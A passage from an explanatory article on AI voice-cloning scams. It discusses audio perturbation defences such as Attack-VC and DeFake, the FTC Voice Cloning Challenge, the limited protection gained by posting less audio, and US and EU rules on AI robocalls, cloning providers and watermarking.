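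Brookman argues that scammers mostly use ready-made commercial products, many of them free or cheap. If so, better checks on those products would stop some opportunists who don't want to install software. But he is generalising from reported cases, and when an impostor calls a family, usually nobody learns which tool was used. Well-organised criminals could easily switch to a downloaded model.

### Spoiling the recording

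People can also alter a recording before posting it, so that listeners hear the same voice but cloning software copies a different one. The software relies on a speaker embedding, a numerical representation of the voice, and a small change to the sound wave can change the embedding a lot.

Wenger and colleagues tested an early program of this kind, Attack-VC, in 2021. Call the original recording x, the added noise δ, and a recording of some other speaker d. If D measures the difference between two embeddings, the program looks for the noise that makes this sum as small as possible:

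D(x + δ, d) − D(x + δ, x) + 0.1 × |δ|

The first term moves the embedding towards the other speaker, the second moves it away from the real one, and the third limits how loud the noise is. Wenger and colleagues added the third term because the original version made people sound inhuman.

They protected recordings of 20 speakers, making 19 versions for each by using every other speaker in turn as d. Recognition software matched fewer than 35% of the clones made from these recordings to the right person. But it matched at most 55% of the protected recordings themselves to the right person, and the distortion was still easy to hear. To get this protection, Dana's brother would have had to spoil the sound of his own videos and know which cloning model the impostor would use.

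That result is now history, since both the protection and the two cloning tools are old. A later proposal called DeFake, by Ning Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis, adds distortions that people are not supposed to hear, according to WashU. It was one of four winners of the FTC's Voice Cloning Challenge in April 2024. The FTC split $35,000 among DeFake and two other small teams:

- AI Detect, which uses AI to tell real voices from synthetic ones.
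- OriginStory, which uses sensors in a recording device to pick up signals from the speaker's throat and mouth, and marks the audio as human.

The security company Pindrop won recognition, but no money, for a detector that checks calls in two-second pieces. The FTC concluded that there was "no single solution". Its *Comment of the Federal Trade Commission* (2024) explains that the judges worked from written descriptions of up to ten pages and optional videos, so a prize is weak evidence that an idea works in practice.

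Noise added to a recording to mislead cloning models has to survive later changes to the recording. Websites compress the videos people upload, and an impostor can filter out noise or play the clip through a loudspeaker and record it again. Newer cloning models also cope better with ordinary background noise, such as a party. They may still fail on noise designed to mislead them, but Dana's brother can't update the protection on a clip that an impostor has already saved. The impostor can try other models on that clip or look for an unprotected one.

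### Keeping a voice off the internet

Posting less audio of oneself, as some people do, offers little protection against voice cloning because one short clip is now enough. Someone who deletes all their own videos could still be heard in a friend's wedding film.

Posting less still has some value. A stranger looking for easy targets may pass over a family whose accounts are private. Private accounts also hide relatives' names, holidays and new jobs, which an impostor could use to make a story plausible. It is also easy to replace a personal voicemail greeting with a standard one. But teachers and podcasters can hardly avoid publishing recordings of their voices.

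People who keep their voices offline are protecting their friends and relatives rather than themselves. If Dana does this, it is harder for a scammer to deceive her brother or her mother by imitating her. Her own risk of getting a call in her brother's cloned voice depends on what he has posted.

### The law on calls and fraud

In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the main US law on robocalls. Robocalls that use these voices remain legal within the existing restrictions on artificial and prerecorded voices. Telemarketers, for instance, need the written consent of the person they call, unless an exemption applies. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a legal alert, explained this the day after the FCC (2024) announced, incorrectly, that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal.

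Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) notes that these restrictions apply even when a live agent controls the artificial voice, so the impostor who calls Dana would probably violate them.

That would make little difference to her, because tricking someone out of money or an identity number was already a crime. The ruling is more useful against mass campaigns, where a state attorney general can act against calls made without consent and doesn't have to prove that each call deceived someone.

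Finding the caller is harder, since they may be abroad and using a false number. Prosecutors can succeed when police identify someone. Hassan's letters describe a New York man who went to prison in 2025 for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. Victims said the callers had used AI to imitate their relatives.

### The law on cloning services

Companies that sell cloning software are easier to find than impostors, but US law puts few specific duties on them. The FTC bans the impersonation of businesses and government agencies. In 2024 it proposed extending the ban to the impersonation of individuals, and to companies that give scammers the means to do it. In its *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025), Consumer Reports was still asking the FTC to finish the rule. The complaint against Speechify relies mainly on the older, general ban on unfair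 and deceptive practices.

The FTC has also become less willing to blame toolmakers for what their customers do. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, an AI service that could generate unlimited fake reviews, so voice-cloning companies now have less reason to fear a similar case. Winters (2026), in *The AI Deception Machine*, criticises such reversals as corporate pardons.

Some states go further. Tennessee's ELVIS Act lets people sue over unauthorised copies of their voices, and it covers suppliers of software whose primary purpose is making such copies. A general cloning service can argue that this isn't its primary purpose, because most of its customers narrate videos or dub films. The complaint against Speechify cites the ELVIS Act, along with the digital forgery laws of Pennsylvania and Washington.

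A cloning company might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Consumer Federation of America argues that Section 230 doesn't protect Speechify, because the company generates the audio itself. Speechify could answer that the customer chose both the voice and the words.

Other laws require companies to mark synthetic speech. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated audio in a form that software can detect. The version adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the start of this duty, which also applies to free and open-source systems. A California law requires large AI providers to put a hidden disclosure in the audio they generate.

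Neither law requires the consent of the person imitated, and the marks may never reach the person who answers the phone. ElevenLabs, for example, attaches signed metadata to its audio files, but a phone call carries only the sound. A watermark within the sound might get through, but the recipient's phone would have to detect it.
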